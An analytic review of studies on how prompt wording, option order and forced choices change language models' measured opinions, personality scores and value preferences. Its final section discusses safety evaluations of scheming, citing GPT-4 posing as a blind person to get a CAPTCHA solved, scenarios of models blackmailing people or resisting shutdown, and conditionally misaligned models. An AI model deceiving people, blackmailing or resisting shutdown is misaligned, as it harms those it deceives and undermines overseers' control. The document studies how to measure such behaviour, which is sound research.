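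ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups that differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the other. This gap is evidence about memory, since a person who could keep only brief notes would also do worse at a long puzzle. It doesn't show how much changing the prompt's separators or layout would affect the score.

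## Whether opinions and personality are less stable than knowledge

Most reported behavioral effects concern opinions, values or personality, so tests with right answers may understate how much those effects depend on the prompt. In July 2026, Kamal and colleagues compared factual questions with opinion questions. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC (science) and CulturalBench-Easy (cultural knowledge), and the opinion questions came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families but didn't name the versions.

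Kamal and colleagues changed each prompt in seven ways, with the temperature at zero. Average consistency was 0.849 on the factual questions and 0.787 on the opinion questions.

| Change | Factual | Opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout (spacing, casing, separators) | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
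| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Opinion answers were less consistent under every kind of change, but the difference was small when only the words changed. Part of this gap may come from the answer scales. The measure counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a complete change of answer, just like a move from "agree" to "disagree". The options in a factual question are usually not so close in meaning.

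### Counting answers to shuffled options

The option-order figures are the most striking in the table and also the least certain. Suppose a question has four options, and a researcher rotates them so that each option appears once in each position. The consistency score then depends heavily on whether the researcher counts the letters a model gives or the content those letters stand for:

| Behavior of the model | Consistency by content | Consistency by letter |
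|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Always chooses A | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Kamal and colleagues say they translated replacement labels back to their original meanings, but they don't say whether they did the same for shuffled options. They mention only that they tracked the correct answer "when one exists", and opinion questions have no correct answer.

The factual score of 0.485 suggests that Kamal and colleagues may have counted letters rather than content. If they had counted content, the models' average accuracy on the shuffled factual questions could be at most 48.5%, because a model can't give the correct answer more often than its most common answer. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, two small models from these families, scored far higher than that in *Flaw or Artifact?* and *Brittlebench*. Kamal and colleagues may have used weaker models. But if they did count letters,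 a low score could mean that a model consistently followed the content of the options.

Without the option-order results, average consistency is 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for opinion questions. The difference falls from 0.062 to 0.046, and nearly half of the remaining difference comes from changes in layout. So the comparison supports a modest difference in consistency between knowledge and opinion, but not the large one the option-order results suggest. The order of the options can decide a model's answer to an opinion question, as it did when GPT-3.5 switched from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, but these figures don't measure how often that happens.

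### Cultural values

How much a shift matters depends on the differences a study is trying to detect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared shifts in models' answers with differences between countries. The researchers put 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. People in 15 countries had answered the same questions, and the standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

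Khan and colleagues tested two changes to how answers are presented. They reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important", and separately asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its number. Every model's answers changed significantly, and the shifts often exceeded 0.114.

Small changes in a model's answers can exceed that benchmark. Neighboring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model that moved by one step on a third of the questions would shift by 0.11 on average. A country's figure combines the answers of many people and can differ from another country's by much less than one step. The result is still a serious problem for a study that places a model closer to Germany than to Japan, because such a study relies on differences of about this size.

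Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. They used GPT-4o to rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, making 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters under different conditions.

| Change to the task | Dimensions with a significant effect | Largest effect |
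|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each one alone | 3 of 6 | 0.168 |
| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 of 6 | 0.088 |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.367 |
| Giving reasons or only a rating | 3 of 6 | 0.770 |

The scale and role effects are standard deviations across three conditions, and the other two effects are differences between two conditions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

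Most of these changes alter the task, although the paper calls them non-semantic. Comparing two candidates is a different task from judging one. Asking for reasons gives the model something to base its rating on. The scales with four and six points have no neutral midpoint, and in a separate test GPT-4o's apparent preference for saving people from some countries disappeared when it could choose a neutral answer. The roles change the framing, and their descriptions differ in more than the job title, since only the hiring manager works for an organization "focused on improvement and progress". The role had its largest effect on long-term versus short-term orientation, where a model might reasonably take that phrase into account.

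Two further tests concerned whether a model's cultural position is coherent. For the extrapolation test, Khan and colleagues had the models answer a 24-question values survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six cultural dimensions, then checked whether scores on only some of the dimensions produced the same groups. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both the models' answers and real human answers. The result is a reason not to judge a culture from one or two dimensions, but it is not evidence that models are less coherent than people.

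In the steering test, models were told to answer as a typical person from one of the 15 countries. The average distance between the models' answers and human answers was 6.14 times the distance between one country's answers and another's. Using software to tune the prompt on examples of human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because national averages tend to lie close together, and a real person, who like the models has to choose one option per question, could be far from all of them.

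Khan and colleagues say their results do not show that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and invite others to try to overturn the findings.

The survey part of that study treats instability as one thing, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad (August 2026) separated its sources for the ten cultural-values questions they put to twelve models. For each model and question, they calculated:

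noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across repeated runs + standard deviation across prompts) ÷ standard deviation between models

A ratio above 1 means that the combined noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio could be calculated for 117 combinations of model and question. It exceeded 1 in 49 of them, and the median was 0.87.

Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if the sources are independent, and Nguyen and Ahmad present the sum as an upper limit. The standard deviations of independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With that formula, the ratio calculated from their published figures is above 1 in about 37 combinations instead of 49. The prompts included changes of assigned identity and tone, and variation across prompts alone exceeded the variation between models in only about 14 combinations.

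The ratio could also be high for a model that hardly varied, because the denominator would be tiny if all twelve models gave nearly the same answer. The ratio shows whether a study can tell models apart on a question, which is necessary for a cultural map, but not whether a model's opinion is stable.

Stability did not follow model size or developer. The median ratio was 1.14 for GPT-4o but 0 for both GPT-4o-mini and the small Qwen2.5-3B. A question could also have a low median ratio across models even if one model's answers varied. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had one of the lowest median ratios, partly because several models always gave the highest score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts.

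### Personality scores

Some of the strongest claims of instability come from research on personality questionnaires. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million responses with their PERSIST testing framework. Most came from open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models answered the 71 statements of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad on a five-point scale. In the main test, Tosato and colleagues presented the statements one at a time in 250 random orders and kept earlier answers in the conversation.

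Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior. A standard deviation of 0.3 is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other would have the same standard deviation. PERSIST also has no factual questions for comparison, so it can't show that personality answers are less stable than knowledge.

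The improvement with size is uncertain too. Larger models gave more extreme scores, generally higher on traits such as agreeableness and lower on traits such as psychopathy. Answers near the end of the scale have less room to vary. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this could make large models look steadier than they are.

They also tested several things that might make answers more stable:

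- **Conversation history:** keeping earlier questions and answers in view made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much more variable, but made the four larger models less variable.
- **Reasoning:** models varied more when they reasoned before answering, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, so each piece of reasoning gave chance more opportunities to change the outcome.
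- **Personas:** playing a Buddhist monk reduced variability, and a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia increased it. Erratic answers may be part of playing the second role.
- **Adapted statements:** rewriting human experiences as model behavior, such as turning "Is depressed, blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.

The last result doesn't contradict the gains that Lee and colleagues reported for TRAIT, because PERSIST kept the format of a self-description.

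An earlier study, *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), also tested the effect of conversation history, using a 120-item personality questionnaire on seven models, including GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three Llama models. History generally made answers more consistent. When the order of the options changed, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs for 12% of items without history and 59% with it. The gains were least reliable for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the three Llama models, which is consistent with the PERSIST result for small models.

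But conversation history also changed the personality scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that the models treat their earlier answers as examples to follow. A model that does this will look consistent even if its answers don't reflect a lasting trait.

When the prompt stays the same, personality profiles are highly repeatable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, five times each in English and Chinese. A model's profiles from different runs were so much closer to each other than to those of other models that they could be used to identify the model. Switching language changed the profiles, but the models were still recognizable.

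Shao and colleagues used the same instructions and item order in these runs, so their main result is about repeated sampling, not changes to the prompt. They describe the profiles as dependent on context. The models gave no valid answer to 13% of the items, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave none to 38%. Models were identifiable partly by which items they left unanswered.

### Opinions that survive rewording

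There is considerable evidence that models' opinions are fairly stable when only the wording changes. An early study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), tested GPT-4o and open models including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Its 8,000 questions covered more than 300 topics in four languages. It compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations, and also put some of the questions to 165 people.

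Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the human participants, or more consistent. On the study's measure of inconsistency, 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal on a question with two possible answers. Across related questions on a topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and the humans averaged 0.29.

The comparison favors the models, however, because Moore and colleagues used a model's probabilities for each option but only a single answer from each person. A model that moves from 60% to 40% "yes" gets a low inconsistency score, while a person whose leaning shifts just as slightly might answer "yes" once and "no" once, which counts as a complete reversal. Scoring probabilities may also help explain why base models seemed more consistent than models with further training, since a model that always gives each option 50% would score as perfectly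 consistent without favoring either side.

The differences between topics are more informative, and they are large even among questions of opinion. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for inconsistency on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and people were also less consistent on euthanasia. Across countries and languages, the models with further training were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. The difference was more than twofold for Llama 3 but only 17% for GPT-4o.

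Newer models' decisions have also stayed mostly the same under paraphrase. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions that involve conflicting values. The researchers reworded the phrases that expressed those values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. At every level of rewording, the models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant.

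*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave matching moral verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, with or without extended reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but Kamal and colleagues also found high consistency under paraphrase.

However, conclusions can change even when answers are mostly stable. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the official wording of the Political Compass Test with a paraphrase. Average answers to the 62 statements correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 between the two versions, but the effect of language changed. Only Mistral Large was reliably further left on economic questions in Spanish than in English with the official wording, compared with four of the five models with the paraphrase.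 The difference between a model's scores in two languages can be small relative to the scores themselves, so minor changes in individual answers can create or remove it.

### Why wording may matter more without a right answer

Kamal and colleagues suggest that wording acts as a cue on opinion questions, which fits the account of language models as role-players. A tone or layout that hints at who is writing helps a model predict an answer about abortion, because writers disagree about it. The same hint helps little with the boiling point of water, on which writers of all kinds agree.

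Another, simpler explanation is that a model may be close to undecided on many opinion questions. Suppose a change of layout lowers the log-odds of a model's preferred answer by 0.5 (log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability). An answer at 95% falls to 92% and remains the model's choice. An answer at 55% falls to 43%, so at temperature zero the model switches to the other answer. The layout had the same effect on the log-odds in both cases, but only the second answer looks unstable.

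If near-ties are the main cause, difficult factual questions should be unstable too. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Gemma-2-9B was much less stable on GPQA Diamond than on the easier ARC-Challenge, which is some evidence for this. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare opinion questions with factual questions on which the model is equally unsure. Kamal and colleagues did not match their questions this way.

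The lack of a verifiable answer may not fully explain the instability. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (Balani and Panda, 2026) compared how much the central claim of a model's reply varied across repeats of the same prompt. Replies varied more when prompts led models to describe subjective experiences than when prompts asked unresolvable philosophical questions. Researchers can't check the answers to either kind of prompt, so something about self-description seems to add instability.

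*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) shows that answers can be almost perfectly stable even when there is no right answer. The researchers offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a cautious person might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 8. The researchers measured the amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the guaranteed payment. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, added 31 different sentences that should not affect a firm preference, and reversed the order of the options.

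The switching point moved by less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 under all three kinds of change. For Claude Opus 5, it moved by 0.86 to 0.95 tokens. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable, because the paper's scores measure variation and a higher score means less stability. The figures for rewriting and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the results, so a few prompts may have had larger effects.

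Mikaelson and colleagues think the steadiest models calculated the gamble's average value and chose whichever option was worth more, a method that gives the same result however the question is worded. Consistent with this, earlier OpenAI models came closer to the calculated value when they could see all the guaranteed amounts together or write out their reasoning.

The researchers then looked at realistic scenarios in which models were cautious rather than simply maximizing the average. When a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closure, prompt changes moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale. When the bad outcome was just a lower quantity, such as less revenue, they moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the first kind of scenario gives the model one clear rule, while the second leaves it to decide each time whether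 to maximize or be cautious.

This is tentative, since it rests on three scenarios of each kind. In some cases, most of the change came from adding "your goal is to maximize X", which alters what the prompt asks for. But the idea fits the difference between women's rights and euthanasia in Moore and colleagues' results. A model may be consistent on any question it has a settled way of answering, whether about facts or values.

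Even a settled rule may apply only in some settings. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but when the gamble was worth $10 million on average, the model would accept about 8% less than that to avoid the risk.

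## Whether preferences survive a change in how choices are posed

A model's preference can stay the same when a question is reworded but still depend on the kind of choice a researcher offers, such as whether the model must pick one of two options or can call them equal. A well-known case is GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

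In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) derived that figure from a much larger experiment on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. Each prompt presented two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They posed each pair they tested 20 times, ten times in each order.

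They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. Each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², because the model's choices are not perfectly consistent. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A computer searches for the utilities that best match the recorded choices.

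If a model's choices were arbitrary, utilities fitted to its choices between some pairs of outcomes would not predict its choices between others. Mazeika and colleagues correctly predicted which outcome GPT-4o preferred in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Predictions were generally more accurate for models with higher MMLU scores. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

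To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their utilities are equal. If both countries have the same slope a, this ratio is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). GPT-4o's curves gave a ratio of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, and lives in Pakistan came out above those in China and the United States.

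This formula can turn a small difference in utility into a large exchange rate. Utilities in the study ranged from about −3 to 3. With a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 between two countries gives an exchange rate of 10 to 1, and a gap of 0.22 gives 3 to 1. A prompt change that shifted utilities only slightly could therefore greatly change the reported exchange rate.

Because the question refers to an "implied state of the world", a model might reasonably consider what else the news implies. A report that a thousand people in Japan escaped starvation would suggest a famine in a rich country, which is bad news in itself. A model could therefore prefer a similar report from a poorer country without valuing the people there more.

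### The original robustness checks

Mazeika and colleagues did test whether the utilities depended on the prompt, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made five kinds of change:

- **Language:** English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** different capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos.
- **Question:** phrasings such as "Which of these choices would you select?"
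- **Labels:** pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y instead of A and B.
- **Context:** a long software-engineering task before the question.

The utilities correlated strongly across the variants in every group, while randomly generated utilities did not. This is much more stability than Llama-2-7B showed in the self-driving car dilemmas, where new labels reversed nearly all of its preferences.

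The correlations are less informative about the exchange rates. When the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, two sets of utilities can correlate strongly even if they order every close pair differently, and lives saved in two countries may be such a pair. All the variants also kept the forced choice, so the checks could not show what GPT-4o would do if it could decline to rank the options.

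Forced choices can still reveal indifference if a researcher presents the options in both orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and their utilities predicted choices better when they averaged the two orders. The same pattern would appear if GPT-4o had a weak bias toward "A" that affected only close comparisons.

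### Adding a neutral answer

After finding large effects of presentation in survey and hiring experiments, Khan and colleagues tested how GPT-4o responds when it can give a neutral answer. They asked it to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. They used the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis, presented every pair in both orders and repeated the test three times.

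On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favored some countries over others.

This was not an exact replication, because Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country instead of fitting utilities, and never varied the number of people. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, so comparing one life with one life tests only whether b differs between countries. It cannot produce an exchange rate, so it neither confirms nor refutes the ten-to-one ratio.

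The forced choice may have created the preference. A person who must name either heads or tails may usually say "heads" without valuing heads more. GPT-4o may likewise have a slight habit that breaks ties between countries and has no effect when the model can call them equal. The habit would have to involve the countries themselves, because a bias toward the first or second option would have canceled out across the two orders.

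The other interpretation is that the neutral answer hides a real preference. Developers train assistants to avoid ranking people by nationality, so "No preference" may be a learned reply to any question that looks like a request for such a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. On this interpretation, the forced choice measured a preference that the five-point scale missed, because the scale recorded only the model's stated position on equality.

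Uniformly neutral answers are consistent with both interpretations. A better test would offer a neutral answer and vary the number of people on each side. The table shows how three kinds of model should answer.

| Choice, with a neutral option | Values all lives equally | Values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives | Gives a stock neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Japanese or 1 American | Neutral | Japanese | Neutral |
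| 1 Japanese or 5 Americans | Americans | Japanese | Neutral |
| 1 Japanese or 20 Americans | Americans | Americans | Neutral |

The second row matters most because a slight habit that only breaks ties should have no effect when one choice saves four more people. A model that still chose the one Japanese person would have a substantial preference. A model that stayed neutral even at 1 against 20 would not be valuing people equally, because it would then choose to save the 20.

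A model that gives a stock neutral reply when asked to choose between countries may or may not have a preference. Researchers could test this by naming only one country in each prompt. They might ask how much of a fixed budget to spend on rescuing 50 people, state the cost and chance of success, and change only the country between prompts. No prompt would ask the model to compare countries, so a difference in the average amounts would reveal unequal treatment.

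### Neutral answers in other tests

GPT-4o's neutrality is not unusual. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 models said they valued with what they chose in moral dilemmas. They measured stated values by asking about pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and measured choices with 3,000 two-action dilemmas. In one version of each test the models had to pick a side, and in the other they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

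When the models could give neutral answers, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of the comparisons between values. The researchers left out those answers, ranked the values using the rest and calculated how well the rankings from the two tests agreed. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice and about 0.7 when only the questions about values allowed neutral answers. It also rose for most of the other models.

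This result gives some support to the view that forced choices create preferences. If the models had firm preferences that didn't show in their neutral answers, forcing them to choose should have produced a ranking that was at least as good. Instead, the forced answers seem to have added noise. But the dilemmas were themselves forced choices about hypothetical situations, and the study did not cover nationality, where developers have more reason to train a model to sound neutral.

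When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 answers from which to rank all 16. With so little data in either test, a low correlation is uninformative and does not mean that the models acted against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues recommend treating neutrality as a result, not as missing data.

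The length of the answer may also affect which preferences a model expresses. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of five small open models from their short and long answers to the same everyday dilemmas. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because the researchers inferred values from the chosen action in the short answers and from the order of the arguments in the long ones.

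Researchers still use forced choices to test newer models. The Center for AI Safety, the organization behind *Utility Engineering*, publishes the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which ranks people, companies and countries by the preferences of models including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It presents every pair in both orders and uses several questions, such as which country the model trusts more to be a force for good. But it offers no neutral answer and drops refusals, so if a model refused most comparisons involving a country, that country's rank would depend on the few it answered.

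### Making one option gradually better

Another way to test a preference is to vary the amount of money offered. A model that values money should never become less likely to choose it as the amount grows. When GPT-4o chose between money and a car, the share of answers favoring the money rose from 0% at $1,000 to 50% at $3,000 and 100% at $10,000.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied this idea to statements from *Utility Engineering*. For each statement, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by changing a single property, such as the depth of a recession. The original and its six variants form a ladder. As a check, GPT-5.5 sorted the shuffled statements in each ladder. The researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders, all of which GPT-5.5 had sorted in exactly the intended order.

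They compared each of the seven statements with 30 fixed statements on other subjects. They asked each question 20 times at temperature zero, ten times in each order, and allowed no neutral answer. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, where a win rate is the share of answers that chose the ladder's statement. A curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows four invented curves.

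| Curve | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Pass |
| One small dip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Fail |
| Steady fall | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Fail |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

Each model produced 3,000 curves. For the three sizes of GPT-5.4, Ajayi and colleagues report the share that passed and the share with a statistically significant upward trend:

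| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The pass rates look low partly because the test is strict. A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a fall, about 74% of curves would pass, which is close to Mini's score with reasoning. The test also treats a change in one answer out of 20 the same as a complete reversal. But many of the falls were probably larger than one answer, because the researchers report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1.

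Flat curves have the opposite problem. A model that would rather save a child from a terminal illness than see any version of a tax reform will produce a flat line at zero. That preference is coherent and the curve passes, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed that the tax reform was getting better. Of the 16 configurations tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without a significant rise.

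The same problem affects the GPT-5.4 results. Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size but also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from flatter curves.

A prediction test supports the same conclusion. Ajayi and colleagues used a statement's place on its ladder and the identity of the fixed statement to predict held-out choices. They scored the predictions with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then repeated the process with the places shuffled. Using the true places instead of the shuffled ones raised the score by 0.24 for Nano without reasoning and 0.26 with it. With reasoning, this gain went from 0.26 to 0.25 for Mini and from 0.18 to 0.22 for the standard model. These changes are small compared with those in the pass rates, although scores that were already above 0.85 had limited room to rise.

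Across all 16 configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, but less strict measures suggest much more order. On average, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. That figure is probably too high, because the significance test treats the 20 answers as independent, and at temperature zero a model mostly repeats itself. A line that only rises or only falls fitted the curves closely, with an average R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit), but this measure scores a steady fall the same as a steady rise.

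When two statements from the same ladder appeared together, models chose the better one about 97% of the time. The standard GPT-5.4 did so 99.0% of the time without reasoning. GPT-5.4 could therefore tell which statement was better, but it was inconsistent when it compared each of them separately with something else.

Whether larger models are more coherent also depends on the measure. GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher pass rate than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate of 60.0% was slightly above GPT-5.4's rate with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. In direct comparisons within a ladder, however, accuracy without reasoning rose from 90.8% for Ministral-3B to 95.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99.0% for GPT-5.4.

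Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, they averaged 89% for ladders about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreement about freedom in their training text. This is plausible, but the averages cover only four ladders in the first category and three in the second.

The frequent dips are compatible with the finding in *Utility Engineering* that large models almost never have cyclical preferences. Both results would be expected from a model with definite preferences between very different outcomes but unreliable ones between similar outcomes. A dip creates a cycle when a model prefers statement 5 to statement 4 on a ladder, but chooses statement 4 over a fixed statement and the fixed statement over statement 5. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot in value, so even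 a rough sense of value would rank them consistently. Neighboring statements on a ladder differ only slightly, and when the fixed statement is about as attractive as both, a small influence from the wording can decide either comparison.

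## Whether safety findings survive rewording

Safety researchers usually study dangerous behavior with simulated situations rather than questionnaires. They give a model a job, some emails and a reason to break a rule, then check whether it lies, sabotages something or resists shutdown. A scenario can run to several pages, so its designers could have written many of its details differently.

### The comparison with ape language

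*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers recorded such signs without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

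Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the scheming literature has similar faults: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" that the results don't justify. One widely repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

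Summerfield and colleagues' point about controls is the one closest to the problem of prompt sensitivity. If a model is told to solve as many problems as it can and also to shut down halfway through, it might sometimes keep working, which sounds like resistance to shutdown. But a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and that wouldn't be considered dangerous. They add that quirks of the input can produce imperfect behavior without any bad intent. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

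### When one counterexample is enough

Researchers who do red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, accept much of this criticism but think it misses the purpose of their work. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, one case of blackmail refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario, even without a control condition or a second wording. They agree that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave require controls, because almost any model will misbehave if the prompt asks it to.

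The disagreement is partly about what kind of claim a study makes. Let r(p) be the share of runs in which a model misbehaves under prompt variant p.

| Claim | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model sometimes blackmails people | r(p) is above zero for at least one p |
| Rate | The model blackmails people in 5% of such situations | The average of r(p), weighted by how often each p occurs, is 5% |
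| Character | The model blackmails people to preserve itself | r(p) rises when the prompt threatens the model, across many wordings |

Prompt sensitivity doesn't disprove a finding that a model can behave harmfully. If a model blackmails someone in one scenario but not in a reworded version, the blackmail still happened. Sensitivity makes such findings harder to dismiss, because a safe result on one wording is weak evidence of safety on the next. Models with conditional misalignment, for instance, looked safe until researchers used a prompt that resembled their training data. Rare triggers can matter too. If one request in 10,000 caused a failure, a model that handled a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

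A claim about how often a model does something is much more vulnerable to rewording, since the rate under one wording may be far from the average across wordings. That average should also weight each situation and wording by how often it occurs in real use, but nobody knows how often an AI system at a real company will face a situation like the one in a blackmail scenario, or how the emails will be written. Claims about a model's character need the most evidence, because the researcher has to show what causes the behavior.

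Summerfield and colleagues reply that even a worst case has to be repeatable. A tennis player who calls one good serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can only tell by watching more serves. The requirement is fair, but a red-teamer can meet it by rerunning the same prompt. Rewording is necessary only if the claim extends beyond that prompt.

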